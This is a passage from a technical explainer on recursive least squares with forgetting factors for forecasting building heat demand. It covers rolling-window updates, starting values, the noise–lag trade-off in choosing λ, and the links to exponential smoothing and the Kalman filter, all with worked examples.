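Keeping the sums R and X′y instead of rebuilding them saves most of the computation. A forecaster who keeps them can discard the old data and still solve the normal equations afresh every hour. The Sherman–Morrison identity then reduces the remaining work from order p³ to order p². That is a factor of about ten here, and the reduction matters more with hundreds of coefficients.

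These savings used to be essential. Riddell (1975), in *Recursive Estimation Algorithms for Economic Research*, gave the example of tracking a spacecraft's orbit, where data arrived often and the onboard computer had little storage. Riddell conceded that economists had less need of the method, but saw that it could also help them look for signs that a relationship is changing. One pass through the data gives the coefficients for every sample length, with little more computation than the final fit requires, and a forecaster can then compare them.

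Refitting every hour is rarely a burden today. At 200,000 multiplications each, all 672 regressions in the Sønderborg study would take about 134 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Recursion is more useful for tuning. To test one value of a filter constant, the forecaster has to replay the whole winter, producing each hour's forecast as it would have been at the time. Over 2,000 hours, refitting from scratch takes about 200 million multiplications per horizon, while RLS takes about 200,000. An optimizer may need dozens of such replays for every horizon.

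A rolling window can be recursive too. After adding the new observation, the forecaster removes the oldest one by running the update with the signs reversed. If x and y now stand for the departing observation,

P* = P + Pxx′P / (1 − x′Px)

β* = β − P*x(y − x′β).

Pollock gives this method, but the paper's expanded formulas reverse the sign of the denominator. Removing (0, 1) from the four points in the example changes the intercept from 0.7 to 0 and the slope from 2.2 to 2.5. A batch fit of the remaining three points gives the same line.

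Stotsky (2025), in *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates*, compares the computational complexity of RLS, which is of order p², with that of refitting a window by matrix inversion, which is of order p³, and notes that recursive window methods also achieve order p². *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) combines adding the newest observation and removing the oldest into a single update. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer RLS to a rolling window. However, a rolling window must store its latest m observations so that each can be removed later.

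### Forecast errors and the in-sample fit

When a new observation arrives, the in-sample sum of squared residuals grows by exactly

e² / (1 + x′Px),

where P is the matrix before the update. In the example, the first three points have a sum of squares of 0.1667. The error of 2.3333 adds 5.4444/3.3333 = 1.6333, which makes 1.8. The four residuals from the new line are 0.3, 0.1, −1.1 and 0.7, and their squares do sum to 1.8.

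The increase has two parts. At the new point, the update closes part of the gap and leaves a residual of e/d, here 0.7, which adds e²/d². The old points now fit worse because the line has moved away from its best position for them, and this adds e² × x′Px/d². These sum to e²(1 + x′Px)/d², or e²/d. Riddell includes this formula among the steps of the algorithm, since it lets the forecaster update standard errors without the old data. Bhimasankaram and Jammalamadaka (1994), in *Recursive Estimation and Testing in General Linear Models*, trace work on updating the sum of squares back to Plackett.

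After the first p observations the fit is normally exact and the sum of squares is zero. Adding up all the later increases gives

in-sample sum of squares = Σ e(t)² / (1 + x(t)′P(t−1)x(t)), from t = p + 1 to n.

Each e(t) on the right is an out-of-sample error, so the in-sample sum of squared errors is a sum of squared out-of-sample errors, each scaled down. In the four-point example, the line through the first two points gives a forecast of 5 for the third, which is 1 too high. The error at the fourth point is 2.3333, so the squared forecast errors sum to 6.44, compared with an in-sample sum of 1.8.

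This explains why the in-sample fit is optimistic. If the model is right, each e² has an expected value of σ²d, so each scaled term has an expected value of σ². There are n − p terms, so the expected in-sample sum is σ²(n − p), and dividing by n gives the σ²(1 − p/n) of the previous section. LS also scores better than RLS in-sample for this reason, even when both end with identical coefficients. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, because x′Px averages roughly p/t. With 10 coefficients, that is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 1,000.

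A recursive residual is the error divided by the square root of d. In the example, the two recursive residuals are −0.41 and 1.28. Dufour (1982) credits the name to Brown, Durbin and Evans, who used these residuals in 1968 and 1975 to test whether regression coefficients are stable over time. If the coefficients are stable and the noise is uncorrelated with equal variance, the recursive residuals are also uncorrelated and have equal variance. Ordinary residuals lack this property because they all depend on the same fitted line.

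Their best-known test, the CUSUM, keeps a running total of the recursive residuals. While the coefficients are stable, the total fluctuates around zero. After a break, many residuals may have the same sign, so the total moves steadily away from zero, and the test rejects stability once it crosses a critical line. Nielsen and Whitby study a test that instead examines the recursive residuals one at a time to detect a single large forecast error. Both tests use quantities that RLS already computes.

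These tests can miss a temporary change that follows a long stable period, because the stable data dominate the estimates. Pollock cites work by Chu, Hornik and Kuan showing that estimates from a rolling window are more likely to reveal it.

### Starting values

The recursion needs starting values for β and P. One option is to wait for p observations with linearly independent regressors, solve for the coefficients once and continue from there. RLS then matches ordinary least squares, apart from rounding.

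Most software starts immediately from a guess instead, usually β(0) = 0 and P(0) equal to a large number α times the identity matrix. Setting P(0) to zero would not work, as Lewis (2020), in *On Multivariate Recursive Least Squares and Extensions*, explains, because the gain would be zero and the coefficients would never move. With a positive α, R starts at 1/α on its diagonal instead of at zero. Following that extra term through the derivation shows that RLS minimizes

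Σ (y − x′b)² + (1/α) × Σ bⱼ²,

where the second sum runs over the coefficients. This is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. If β(0) is not zero, the penalty applies to the distance from β(0).

Lewis reports that the common advice is to set α to about a million, which makes the penalty tiny. Bacher and colleagues start R with 1/10,000 on the diagonal, so their α is 10,000. In the four-point example, an α of 10,000 changes the coefficients only in the fifth decimal place. Setting α to 1 would give an intercept of 0.77 and a slope of 2.03, instead of 0.7 and 2.2.

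The effect of the starting value also depends on the regressors' units. A start of 1/10,000 has the same effect as adding one invented observation per coefficient, in which that regressor is 0.01, the others are 0 and the outcome is 0. This is negligible next to temperatures of several degrees. But if a model's only regressor has values around 0.001, its sum of squares after 100 observations is also 1/10,000, so the penalty still halves the coefficient. Rescaling the regressor solves the problem.

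Without forgetting, the penalty never disappears, but it matters less as R grows. Galimberti (2020), in *Information weighting under least squares adaptive learning*, shows that RLS with arbitrary starting values is a penalized regression, and equals ordinary least squares only if we disregard those values. This is important in models of how people form economic expectations, where researchers often choose starting values to represent initial beliefs. Galimberti calculates that, with λ = 0.98 and quarterly data, such beliefs outweigh all the observations combined for about eight and a half years. In these models R is an average rather than a sum, so its starting value counts for far more than 1/10,000.

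A forecaster can remove the penalty in several ways. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation* (2025) lets it fade over time. Pollock suggests treating the starting values as invented observations and dropping them one at a time, as in a rolling window, until only real data remain. Each real observation has to enter before an invented one leaves, or there will be too few observations to determine the coefficients.

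Other users want the penalty, which guarantees a unique solution when the data alone do not (*Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares*, 2021). *Streaming Operator Inference for Model Reduction of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds small models of large simulations and starts P at the inverse of a user-supplied penalty matrix.

Even with a negligible penalty, the first forecasts are poor. With β(0) = 0, the first forecast is zero whatever the inputs. Until there are p observations, the data can't determine all the coefficients, and x′Px remains large for some time after that. Forecasters therefore leave a burn-in period out of the score, while still using it to update the coefficients. Bacher and colleagues leave out the first five days in their worked example. For hourly data that is 120 observations, so the daily curve is fitted to five observations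 at each hour of the day. With ten coefficients, estimation error then adds very roughly 10/120, or 8%, to the expected squared error.

### Updating a model for a longer horizon

When forecasting k steps ahead, the outcomes for the newest inputs are not yet known, so the update at time t pairs y(t) with x(t|t−k), the inputs for time t as known at time t−k. The next forecast applies the updated coefficients to x(t+k|t).

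With RLS, the program can discard an observation after using it to update the coefficients, but it must store the inputs until the outcome is known. A model for horizon k needs its last k input vectors. Separate models for horizons 1 to 42 need 1 + 2 + … + 42 = 903 vectors in total, which is a small and fixed amount.

The error used in the update also differs from the error of the issued forecast. In a 24-hour model, the forecast issued yesterday for noon today used the coefficients from noon yesterday. The formula in Bacher and colleagues' package compares demand at noon today with a forecast recalculated from the coefficients at 11:00 today, which have had 23 more updates. The error of the recalculated forecast is the right one for reaching the least-squares solution, and the identity for the sum of squares applies to it. To measure accuracy, the forecaster should save each forecast when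 issuing it and score the saved forecast.

If the building changes at noon, the forecaster has already issued the 24-hour model's forecasts for the next 24 hours, and no updating method can improve them. The forecaster can only replace them with new forecasts from the shorter-horizon models.

A change in the inputs causes a different delay. Suppose the weather service switches to a better forecasting system at noon on Monday. The 24-hour model starts using the new temperature forecasts immediately, but with coefficients fitted to the old ones. The first outcome that can correct the coefficients arrives at noon on Tuesday. Fitting the model to observed temperatures would avoid the wait, but the coefficients would be right for perfect weather forecasts and give too much weight to real ones.

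## What the forgetting factor does

With a forgetting factor λ, the newest observation has weight 1, the previous one λ, the one before that λ², and so on. At time t, the coefficients minimize the discounted sum of squares

Σ λ^(t−s) × (y(s) − x(s)′b)², from s = 1 to t.

Nielsen calls this use of weights a "hack". Weighted regression normally gives less weight to noisier observations, but last month's meter readings were as accurate as today's. They may describe a building that has since changed. This difference affects prediction intervals, which looked too narrow when Nielsen computed them with the standard weighted formulas. To correct this, the lecture replaces the number of observations with the sum of the weights when estimating the error variance.

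### The change to the recursion

The information matrix now shrinks a little before each new observation adds to it:

R(t) = λR(t−1) + xx′.

The running sum X′y shrinks by the same factor. Repeating the derivation with λR(t−1) in place of R(t−1) gives the same correction as before,

β(t) = β(t−1) + P(t)x × e,

so λ affects the coefficients only through P. The inverse of λR(t−1) is P(t−1)/λ, and putting that into the Sherman–Morrison identity changes two steps of the algorithm. The number d becomes λ + x′Px instead of 1 + x′Px, and the last step becomes P = (P − Kv′)/λ. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026), which applies RLS to electricity grids, uses the recursion in this form. Zhang writes the update of P as one formula, but with a plus sign where there should be a minus.

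We can redo the last step of the four-point example with λ = 0.8. The old line was 1.1667 + 1.5u, the new point is (3, 8), and the forecast error is still 2.3333.

- d is 0.8 + 2.3333 = 3.1333.
- The gain is (−0.6667, 1)/3.1333 = (−0.213, 0.319).
- The intercept becomes 0.670 and the slope becomes 2.245, compared with 0.7 and 2.2 without forgetting.
- The new P has rows (0.864, −0.359) and (−0.359, 0.226).

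The line now passes 0.60 below the new point instead of 0.70. P is larger than it was without forgetting, so the next error will also move the coefficients further. The three old points all have weight 0.8 here because forgetting starts only at the fourth point. If forgetting had started at the first point, the weights would be 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and the line would be 0.544 + 2.295u.

Dividing by λ stops P from shrinking to zero over a long run. In a model with only a constant, R is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1−λ), so the gain settles at 1−λ. With λ = 0.99, each new error moves the estimated mean by 1% of that error, whether the recursion has been running for 2,000 hours or 20,000.

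Forgetting also removes the influence of the starting values. In *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023), the criterion multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting coefficients by λ raised to the number of updates. After 500 updates with λ = 0.99, less than 1% of the penalty's original weight is left.

### How long the memory is

There are several ways to express a forgetting factor as a number of observations.

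| λ | Half-life | Memory length, 1/(1−λ) | Equally weighted sample with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

The half-life is the number of steps after which an observation has lost half its weight, and the memory length is the total weight of all past observations. The last column is useful for judging how noisy the estimates will be. The variance of a weighted mean is σ² times Σw²/(Σw)². With exponential weights, Σw is 1/(1−λ) and Σw² is 1/(1−λ²), so the variance is

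σ² × (1−λ)/(1+λ).

An ordinary mean of n observations has variance σ²/n, which equals the variance of the exponentially weighted mean when n = (1+λ)/(1−λ). That is nearly twice the memory length, because the many old observations with small weights still average out some noise. Movellan derives this result in *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing* and also gives a version for short histories. Forgetting loses very little precision early on, when few observations are old enough to have small weights. With λ = 0.99 and only 100 observations, the weighted mean is as precise as an ordinary mean of 92.

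The weighted average age of the observations is λ/(1−λ) steps, or 99 steps for λ = 0.99. An equally weighted window of 199 observations, which matches the variance, has the same average age.

If the coefficients drift, the estimates lag behind them by about λ/(1−λ) steps. Niedźwiecki (2008), in *On ‘cheap smoothing’ opportunities in identification of time-varying systems*, therefore treats today's estimate as an estimate of the coefficients that many steps ago, which makes it more accurate without extra computation. A forecaster can't do this, because forecasting requires tomorrow's coefficients. But someone who plots the coefficients after the winter to find out when the heating system began to deteriorate should shift the curves back by λ/(1−λ) hours.

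All these figures count updates, so the time they cover depends on how often the estimator updates. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values for slowly changing systems. With λ = 0.99, hourly data lose half their weight in just under three days, while quarterly economic data take 17 years. To keep the same memory when moving from hourly to daily data, the forecaster has to raise λ to the power of 24, which turns 0.995 into 0.887. The grid estimator in *Passive Identification* updates only when the current varies enough to be informative, so its memory is measured in accepted samples rather than seconds.

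Nielsen also gives a lower limit for λ, based on the requirement that the total weight exceed the number of coefficients, p. With ten coefficients, λ must be above 0.9. Forecasts usually need a λ well above this limit, because the coefficients are very noisy when the total weight is barely larger than p.

### After a break

Suppose the forecaster is estimating a mean, and after 200 observations the mean jumps to a new level and stays there. The estimate is now a mixture of the two levels. Its expected error is the size of the jump times the old observations' share of the total weight.

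Twenty steps after the jump, that share is 200/220, or 91%, with equal weights. With exponential weights and a long history, it is λ²⁰, which is 82% for λ = 0.99 and 36% for λ = 0.95. With only 200 earlier observations, the figure for λ = 0.99 is 80%. The error falls to a tenth of the jump after 45 steps with λ = 0.95, after about 216 with λ = 0.99, and after 1,800 with equal weights.

With equal weights, a longer history makes a change more damaging. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) illustrates this with the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a relative of equal-weight least squares whose guarantee is close to the best possible when one set of coefficients is good enough for the whole series. If the outcome is −1 for the first half of the series and +1 for the second, this forecaster's excess loss grows in proportion to the series length. A running mean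 has the same problem. With 1,000 outcomes at each level, its squared errors after the change total about 2,000. With λ = 0.95, they total 41, however long the first half was.

A programming exercise from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, shows that a regression line behaves the same way. It generates 200 points around the line 2 − 3x, then another 200 around −2 + 3x. A single least-squares fit to all 400 points gives an intercept and slope near zero, which describes neither half. RLS with λ = 0.99 moves most of the way to the new line, but the old points still have 12% of the weight at the end, so the intercept is near −1.5 and the slope near 2.3.

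After a sudden change, a rolling window with equal weights recovers more slowly than exponential forgetting at first but finishes sooner. With λ = 0.95 and a window of 39 observations, which give equally noisy estimates, 36% of the error remains after 20 steps with forgetting and 49% with the window. The two are level after about 32 steps, and after 39 the window has no error left, while forgetting still has 14%. Over the whole recovery, the squared errors add up to 10.3 times the squared jump with forgetting and 13.5 times with the window. Stotsky argues that a window with a hard cutoff adapts faster to sudden changes because it removes the long tail of old data, which is only partly true when the weights are equal. Stotsky's own method keeps exponential weights inside the window, so it combines the quick start with the hard cutoff, but its estimates are slightly noisier.

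### Drift, noise and lag

A small λ speeds up the recovery from a break but makes the estimate noisier at all other times. To find the best compromise we need to know how the relationship changes. The standard example is a mean that follows a random walk:

y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t), with μ(t) = μ(t−1) + w(t).

The noise ε has variance σ² and each step w has variance q. (This q is unrelated to the vector q(t) in the derivation of RLS.) The forecast of y(t+1) is the exponentially weighted mean of the outcomes up to time t. Its error has three independent parts.

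The noise in the new outcome contributes σ², which no method can avoid. The noise in the old outcomes contributes σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ), as calculated above. The remaining part comes from the movement of the mean. The forecast misses the latest step w(t+1) completely. The step before that affects only the newest observation, which has a share 1−λ of the weight, so the forecast misses a fraction λ of it. It misses λ² of the previous one, and so on. The variance of all these missed pieces is q(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …), or q/(1−λ²). Together,

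MSFE = σ² + σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ) + q/(1−λ²).

The middle term is the noise term, and the last is the lag term. As λ approaches 1, the noise term falls and the lag term rises without limit. A random walk is in effect a small break at every step, so the lag term is the total extra squared error during recovery from a break, multiplied by q.

To find the best λ, write the noise and lag terms over a common denominator:

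(σ²(1−λ)² + q) / (1−λ²).

Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives

(1−λ)²/λ = q/σ².

The best λ depends only on the ratio of the drift variance to the noise variance. When the drift is slow, 1−λ is close to the square root of this ratio, so the best memory length is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by the standard deviation of a single drift step. If a typical step is a tenth the size of the noise, the best memory length is about ten observations. Substituting the condition for the best λ into the MSFE gives a minimum of σ²/λ.

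For q/σ² = 0.01, the results in units of σ² are:

| Weights | Noise term | Lag term | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 1.139 |
| λ = 0.905 (best) | 0.050 | 0.055 | 1.105 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 1.128 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 1.508 |
| Equal weights, 300 observations | 0.003 | 1.005 | 2.008 |

The curve is quite flat around the best value, so a forecaster needs only a rough value for λ. Halving the memory from about 10 observations to 5 raises the MSFE by 3%, and doubling it to 20 raises it by 2%. But a λ of 0.99 makes the memory ten times too long and raises the RMSE by 17%. The equal-weight mean is worse still, and its lag term keeps growing as data accumulate. Its MSFE would be 11σ² with 3,000 observations.

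This is a lot of drift, though: over a winter of 2,000 hours, such a mean would typically drift 4.5 noise standard deviations from its start. If q/σ² is 0.0001 instead, it drifts about 0.45 standard deviations and the best λ is 0.99. The MSFE is then 1.010σ², against 1.067σ² for the equal-weight mean of the whole winter, so forgetting reduces the RMSE by less than 3%.

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, reach the same condition for the best λ by looking for the best weights of any shape for the random-walk model. They find that with a long history these weights are very close to exponential, so no other weighting of the same observations would do noticeably better. The approximation can be poor when the history is short and λ is close to 1, and after a single break the best weights have a different shape. The Kalman filter, which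 the next section covers, gives the same exponential weights for the random-walk model.

At longer horizons, a drifting mean has more time to move before the outcome occurs. This adds (k−1)q to the MSFE at horizon k, whatever λ is, so the best λ doesn't depend on the horizon. Nielsen, however, says that a larger λ is generally better at longer horizons. This makes sense for a trend line, the lecture's main example, because the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance ahead.

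### Several coefficients

With p coefficients, the noise term grows roughly in proportion to p. When λ is close to 1 and the regressors behave similarly over time, R stays near Φ/(1−λ), where Φ is the average of xx′. Niedźwiecki uses the equivalent approximation P ≈ (1−λ)Φ⁻¹. The noise in past outcomes then gives the coefficients a covariance matrix of about σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ) × Φ⁻¹. The average of x′Φ⁻¹x is p, so

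MSFE ≈ σ² + pσ²(1−λ)/(1+λ) + q/(1−λ²).

Here q is the variance of x′w, the change in the forecast when the coefficients take one step w. The noise term is the familiar σ²p/n, with the equal-variance sample size in place of n. The condition for the best λ becomes

(1−λ)²/λ = q/(pσ²).

Suppose a model has ten coefficients but only the constant drifts, with q/σ² = 0.01 as before. The best λ rises from 0.905 to 0.969 and the MSFE from 1.105σ² to 1.321σ². Weighting all the data equally would give better estimates of the other nine coefficients, which don't change, but a single λ discounts old data for every coefficient. If all ten drift as much as the constant does here, q is ten times as large and the formula gives 0.905 again.

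Engineers know this trade-off well. *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) has a noise term of p(1−λ)/2 times the minimum error and a lag term proportional to 1/(2(1−λ)). These match the formula above when λ is near 1, since 1+λ is then nearly 2. *RLS-Based Adaptive Dereverberation Tracing Abrupt Position Change of Target Speaker* (2018) uses the same two terms for a program that removes echoes from speech. The program works better with a λ close to 1 while the speaker stays still, but it needs a small λ when the speaker moves.

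The general pattern doesn't depend on the details of the random walk. *Performance analysis of the generalized projection identification for time-varying systems* (Ding, Xu and Zhu, 2016) quotes an upper limit on the coefficient error that earlier researchers derived. The limit has one term proportional to (1−λ) times the noise variance, another proportional to the squared drift divided by (1−λ), and some smaller terms. *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on simulated copies of mobile networks, derives a similar limit and concludes that the best 1−λ is proportional to the size of the drift divided by the size of the noise, which for the random walk is the square-root rule.

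*Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) needs no probability model and compares a discounted regression with any sequence of coefficients chosen in hindsight. With p coefficients and T steps, a two-layer version of the method has an excess loss of order p log T + √(pTC), where C measures how much the chosen coefficients change. This guarantee covers erratic changes that no random walk would produce, but it's too loose to help a forecaster choose λ.

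The formula with p coefficients is less reliable than the one for a mean. It requires:

- a memory much longer than p;
- regressors whose typical size and correlations stay the same over time, with no column an exact combination of the others;
- coefficients that change slowly compared with the regressors;
- noise that is uncorrelated over time.

The first condition fails in the example where all ten coefficients drift. At λ = 0.9, the equal-variance sample is only 19 observations for ten coefficients, and the formula gives a noise term of 0.53σ². But for 19 equally weighted observations with new, normally distributed inputs, the exact noise term, σ²p/(n − p − 1), is 1.25σ², more than twice as much. Ding and colleagues make a related criticism of the upper limit they quote, which stays finite in the noise-free case as λ approaches zero, even though P grows without bound.

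Heat demand data are likely to violate the conditions on the regressors. With λ = 0.99 and hourly data, the memory is about four days. The temperature may hardly change in that time, so recent data contain much less information about its coefficient than the winter-long average Φ suggests. The noise term is then too small, especially for the first forecast after the weather changes.

### Smooth changes and sliding windows

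Coefficients that follow a random walk change direction unpredictably at every step. Many real coefficients probably change more smoothly, as when a heating system slowly wears out. In *Tracking performance of RLS algorithms in WSSUS channels*, Zakharov and Shen (2026) analyze smooth changes in radio channels, where the received signal is a weighted sum of the last p transmitted values and the weights vary over time. They compare exponential forgetting with a sliding (rolling) window.

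Let v be the mean squared change of a coefficient per step, relative to the coefficient's own variance. Their main results for the coefficient error, also relative to the coefficients' variance, are:

| | Noise term | Main lag term |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window of m observations | p/(m × SNR) | vm²/4 |
| Exponential forgetting | p(1−λ)/((1+λ) × SNR) | v/(ln λ)² |

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. The noise terms are equal when m = (1+λ)/(1−λ), as before. At that window length the lag terms are almost identical too. For λ = 0.99 and m = 199, m/2 and −1/ln λ are both 99.5. The lag terms nearly match because a coefficient moving in a straight line gives a lag error equal to its speed times the average age of the data, which is the same for both methods.

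Two smaller terms slightly favour the sliding window. One comes from the curvature of the coefficient's path, and the other from coefficients moving within the window, which leaves residuals that act like extra noise. For ten coefficients whose fastest swings take 10,000 steps, with λ = 0.99 and m = 199, the formulas give exponential forgetting an error about 1% higher, leaving observation noise aside. In the simulations with slow changes, the formulas for the two standard methods were off by up to about 1.4%, so exponential forgetting and the sliding window are effectively tied.

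The simulations also contained no observation noise. Zakharov and Shen took the noise terms from earlier work and tested only the other terms. They acknowledge that several of their simplifications still need justification, including replacing sums with integrals and treating each coefficient separately.

Under a random walk, exponential forgetting has a clearer advantage over a sliding window. At equal noise, its lag term is about three quarters of the window's, the same ratio as for the recovery from a break. With q/σ² = 0.01, the best window for a mean has 17 observations and an MSFE of 1.121σ², while the best λ gives 1.105σ². The RMSEs still differ by only 0.7%, and the length of the memory matters far more than the shape of the weights.

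The best memory length depends on how the coefficients move. The lag term grows in proportion to the memory length under a random walk, but in proportion to its square under smooth change. Halving the step size of a random walk roughly doubles the best memory length, while halving the speed of smooth change increases it by only about 60%.

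## How it relates to exponential smoothing and the Kalman filter

When a model contains only a constant, RLS with forgetting is the same as simple exponential smoothing, one of the most widely used forecasting methods in business. The gain settles at 1−λ, as the previous section showed, so the update becomes

new estimate = old estimate + (1−λ) × error = λ × old estimate + (1−λ) × newest value.

*Equations for the Smoothing Models*, in the SAS software documentation, gives the same update with the smoothing weight α in place of 1−λ. A smoothing weight of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a forgetting factor λ of 0.9.

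*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the method to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy who worked on tracking submarines in 1944. In the 1950s, Brown adapted it to forecast demand for spare parts. The Navy adopted the method in its inventory systems because it required less data storage than moving averages.

Discounting the likelihood of normally distributed data instead of their squared errors gives the same average. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) use this to extend smoothing to other kinds of data, such as counts and proportions, in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*. They also add an optional pull towards the long-run mean.

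### When exponential smoothing is optimal

In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed exponential smoothing as a plausible account of how consumers forecast their income. John Muth then worked backwards to find a series for which exponential smoothing would be the best forecast. In 1960 he published his answer, a random walk plus noise, which is the drifting mean of the previous section. The best λ for that series satisfies (1−λ)²/λ = q/σ². QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an economics lecture, works through an example where the standard deviation is 5 for the noise and 1 for the drift steps, so q/σ² is 0.04. The best λ is then 0.819, which puts a weight of 0.181 on the newest value.

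We can reach the same result by taking differences, as Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, does. With w for the drift step and ε for the noise,

y(t) − y(t−1) = w(t) + ε(t) − ε(t−1).

Neighbouring differences share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Differences further apart are uncorrelated. We can always write a series with this pattern as u(t) − θu(t−1), where u is white noise. Matching the variances and covariances gives (1−θ)²/θ = q/σ², so θ equals the best λ. Statisticians call the model for the original series ARIMA(0,1,1). ARIMA models describe a series or its differences using their own past values and past noise.

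In Muth's model, even an accurate old reading deserves less weight than a new one, because it differs from today's mean by its own noise plus every step the mean has taken since. McCulloch (2024), in *Adaptive Least Squares*, points out that the variance of this difference grows linearly with the reading's age, not exponentially. The best weights still decline exponentially with age because old readings share many of the same steps, so their errors are correlated.

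### A discounted straight line

Brown's double exponential smoothing handles a trend. It smooths the series once to get s′, then smooths s′ with the same weight to get s″. aixCAPE's *Brown’s Double Exponential Smoothing* gives the rest of the method as

- level = 2s′ − s″
- slope = (s′ − s″) × α/(1−α)
- forecast m steps ahead = level + m × slope.

These are the coefficients that discounted least squares gives for a straight line in time, with λ = 1−α and a long history. The normal equations make the weighted residuals sum to zero, and they also make the products of those residuals with age sum to zero. The weights in s′ are proportional to λʲ, where j is the age of an observation, and those in s″ are proportional to (j+1)λʲ. Both averages therefore stay the same if we replace the observations with points on the fitted line. The average age is λ/(1−λ) in s′ and twice that in s″. If the line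 is rising, s′ is below its current level by the slope times λ/(1−λ), and s″ is below it by twice as much. Dividing the gap s′ − s″ by λ/(1−λ) therefore gives the slope, and adding the gap to s′ gives the level.

For example, DTU's *Examples for Time Series Aanalysis 02417, Lecture 3* (2025) uses RLS with λ = 0.6 to fit a line to yearly visitor numbers for Australia. Once the effect of the short history has faded, this is double exponential smoothing with α = 0.4.

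A single λ determines how strongly both the level and the slope respond to errors. In the long run, each error moves the level by 1−λ² of its size and the slope by (1−λ)², or 19% and 1% when λ = 0.9. Charles Holt independently developed a method in the 1950s that lets the forecaster set the two speeds separately. Holt's method is optimal for a trend model in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010). In that model, the second difference of the series is the current noise term plus a weighted sum of the previous two, with both weights free to vary. Brown's method corresponds to the special case u(t) − 2λu(t−1) + λ²u(t−2), which Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Double Exponential Smoothing* describes as having equal roots.

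Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, object to this restriction. They prove that each of Brown's methods gives the best forecasts if and only if the series follows one particular ARIMA model, and they see no reason why real series should favour those models. Their example is IBM's daily share price, to which Brown had fitted a quadratic curve with λ = 0.9. The curve's one-day-ahead forecasts had a mean squared error of 187, compared with 92 for a model that Box and Jenkins had chosen from the data. That model was close to a random walk, so its forecasts were close to the latest price.

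The example is a better warning against a badly chosen curve and memory than against discounting, since a discounted mean with λ near zero would also have forecast roughly the latest price. Successive one-day errors had a correlation of 0.71, which showed the problem clearly. Gardner adds that exponential smoothing is optimal for a broader class of models than ARIMA. McKenzie and Gardner include some models in which the errors grow with the level of the series.

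### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter extends Muth's model from a mean to a set of regression coefficients. The model has two equations:

y(t) = x(t)′β(t) + ε(t)

β(t) = β(t−1) + w(t).

Here w is a vector of p random steps, one for each coefficient. To keep the formulas short, we measure all variances in units of σ², the variance of ε. The matrix Q has the variances of the steps on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

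The filter stores an estimate of β and a matrix P, the covariance matrix of the errors in that estimate. At each time step it first allows for drift. The average random step is zero, so the estimate stays the same, but the true coefficients have probably moved and the uncertainty grows:

P⁻ = P + Q.

Then the new outcome arrives, with forecast error e, and the filter corrects both the estimate and its uncertainty:

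K = P⁻x / (1 + x′P⁻x)

new β = β + Ke

new P = P⁻ − Kx′P⁻.

For a mean, the gain K is P⁻/(1 + P⁻), the share of the forecast error's variance that comes from uncertainty about the mean. If that uncertainty is a quarter of the noise variance, the estimate moves by 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the forecast error. The filter gives the conditional mean of β when the noise and the steps are normally distributed, and still gives the best linear estimate when they aren't.

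If Q is zero, the coefficients never change and P⁻ equals P. The Kalman filter's steps are then the same as those of RLS without forgetting (λ = 1).

### The drift that forgetting implies

RLS with forgetting has the gain Px/(λ + x′Px). Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives

(P/λ)x / (1 + x′(P/λ)x),

which is the Kalman gain with P/λ in place of P⁻. The update of P matches in the same way. Forgetting therefore replaces P with P/λ before each update, where the Kalman filter would use P + Q. Since

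P/λ = P + (1/λ − 1)P,

forgetting amounts to assuming that the coefficients take random steps with covariance matrix Q = (1/λ − 1)P. With λ = 0.99, each step adds about 1% to the variance of every coefficient.

This equivalence is exact. Lennart Ljung and Thomas Sargent proposed making Q proportional to P in the 1990s, but McCulloch found an error in their version of the filter. The error had led Sargent to say that RLS follows only approximately from that assumption.

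The implied drift is odd because P, and so the drift, is largest in the directions where the data contain the least information. For the straight line through the points at u = 0, 1 and 2 from the earlier example, with λ = 0.8, forgetting implies that the height of the line takes a random step with variance 0.08 at u = 1, in the middle of the data, but 0.58 at u = 3 and 10.2 at u = 10. For a building, it implies that after a very cold week the demand at 15 °C drifts much faster than the demand at −5 °C, and I know of no physical reason for that.

 

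The assumption has two practical advantages. The forecasts don't depend on the regressors' units or on where their scales start. The implied steps in the intercept and the slope are also correlated, so the line pivots near the centre of the data. McCulloch argues this is natural, because a change in one slope would ordinarily come with compensating changes in the intercept and in the slopes of related regressors.

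### A separate speed for each coefficient

With a fixed Q, the forecaster chooses a drift rate for each coefficient. In the previous section's example with ten coefficients, only the constant drifted, and the best single λ gave an MSFE of 1.321σ². A Kalman filter whose Q is zero except for the constant would eventually estimate the other nine coefficients almost perfectly. Its MSFE would approach 1.105σ², the value for a drifting mean alone, and its RMSE would be about 8.5% lower than with the best single λ.

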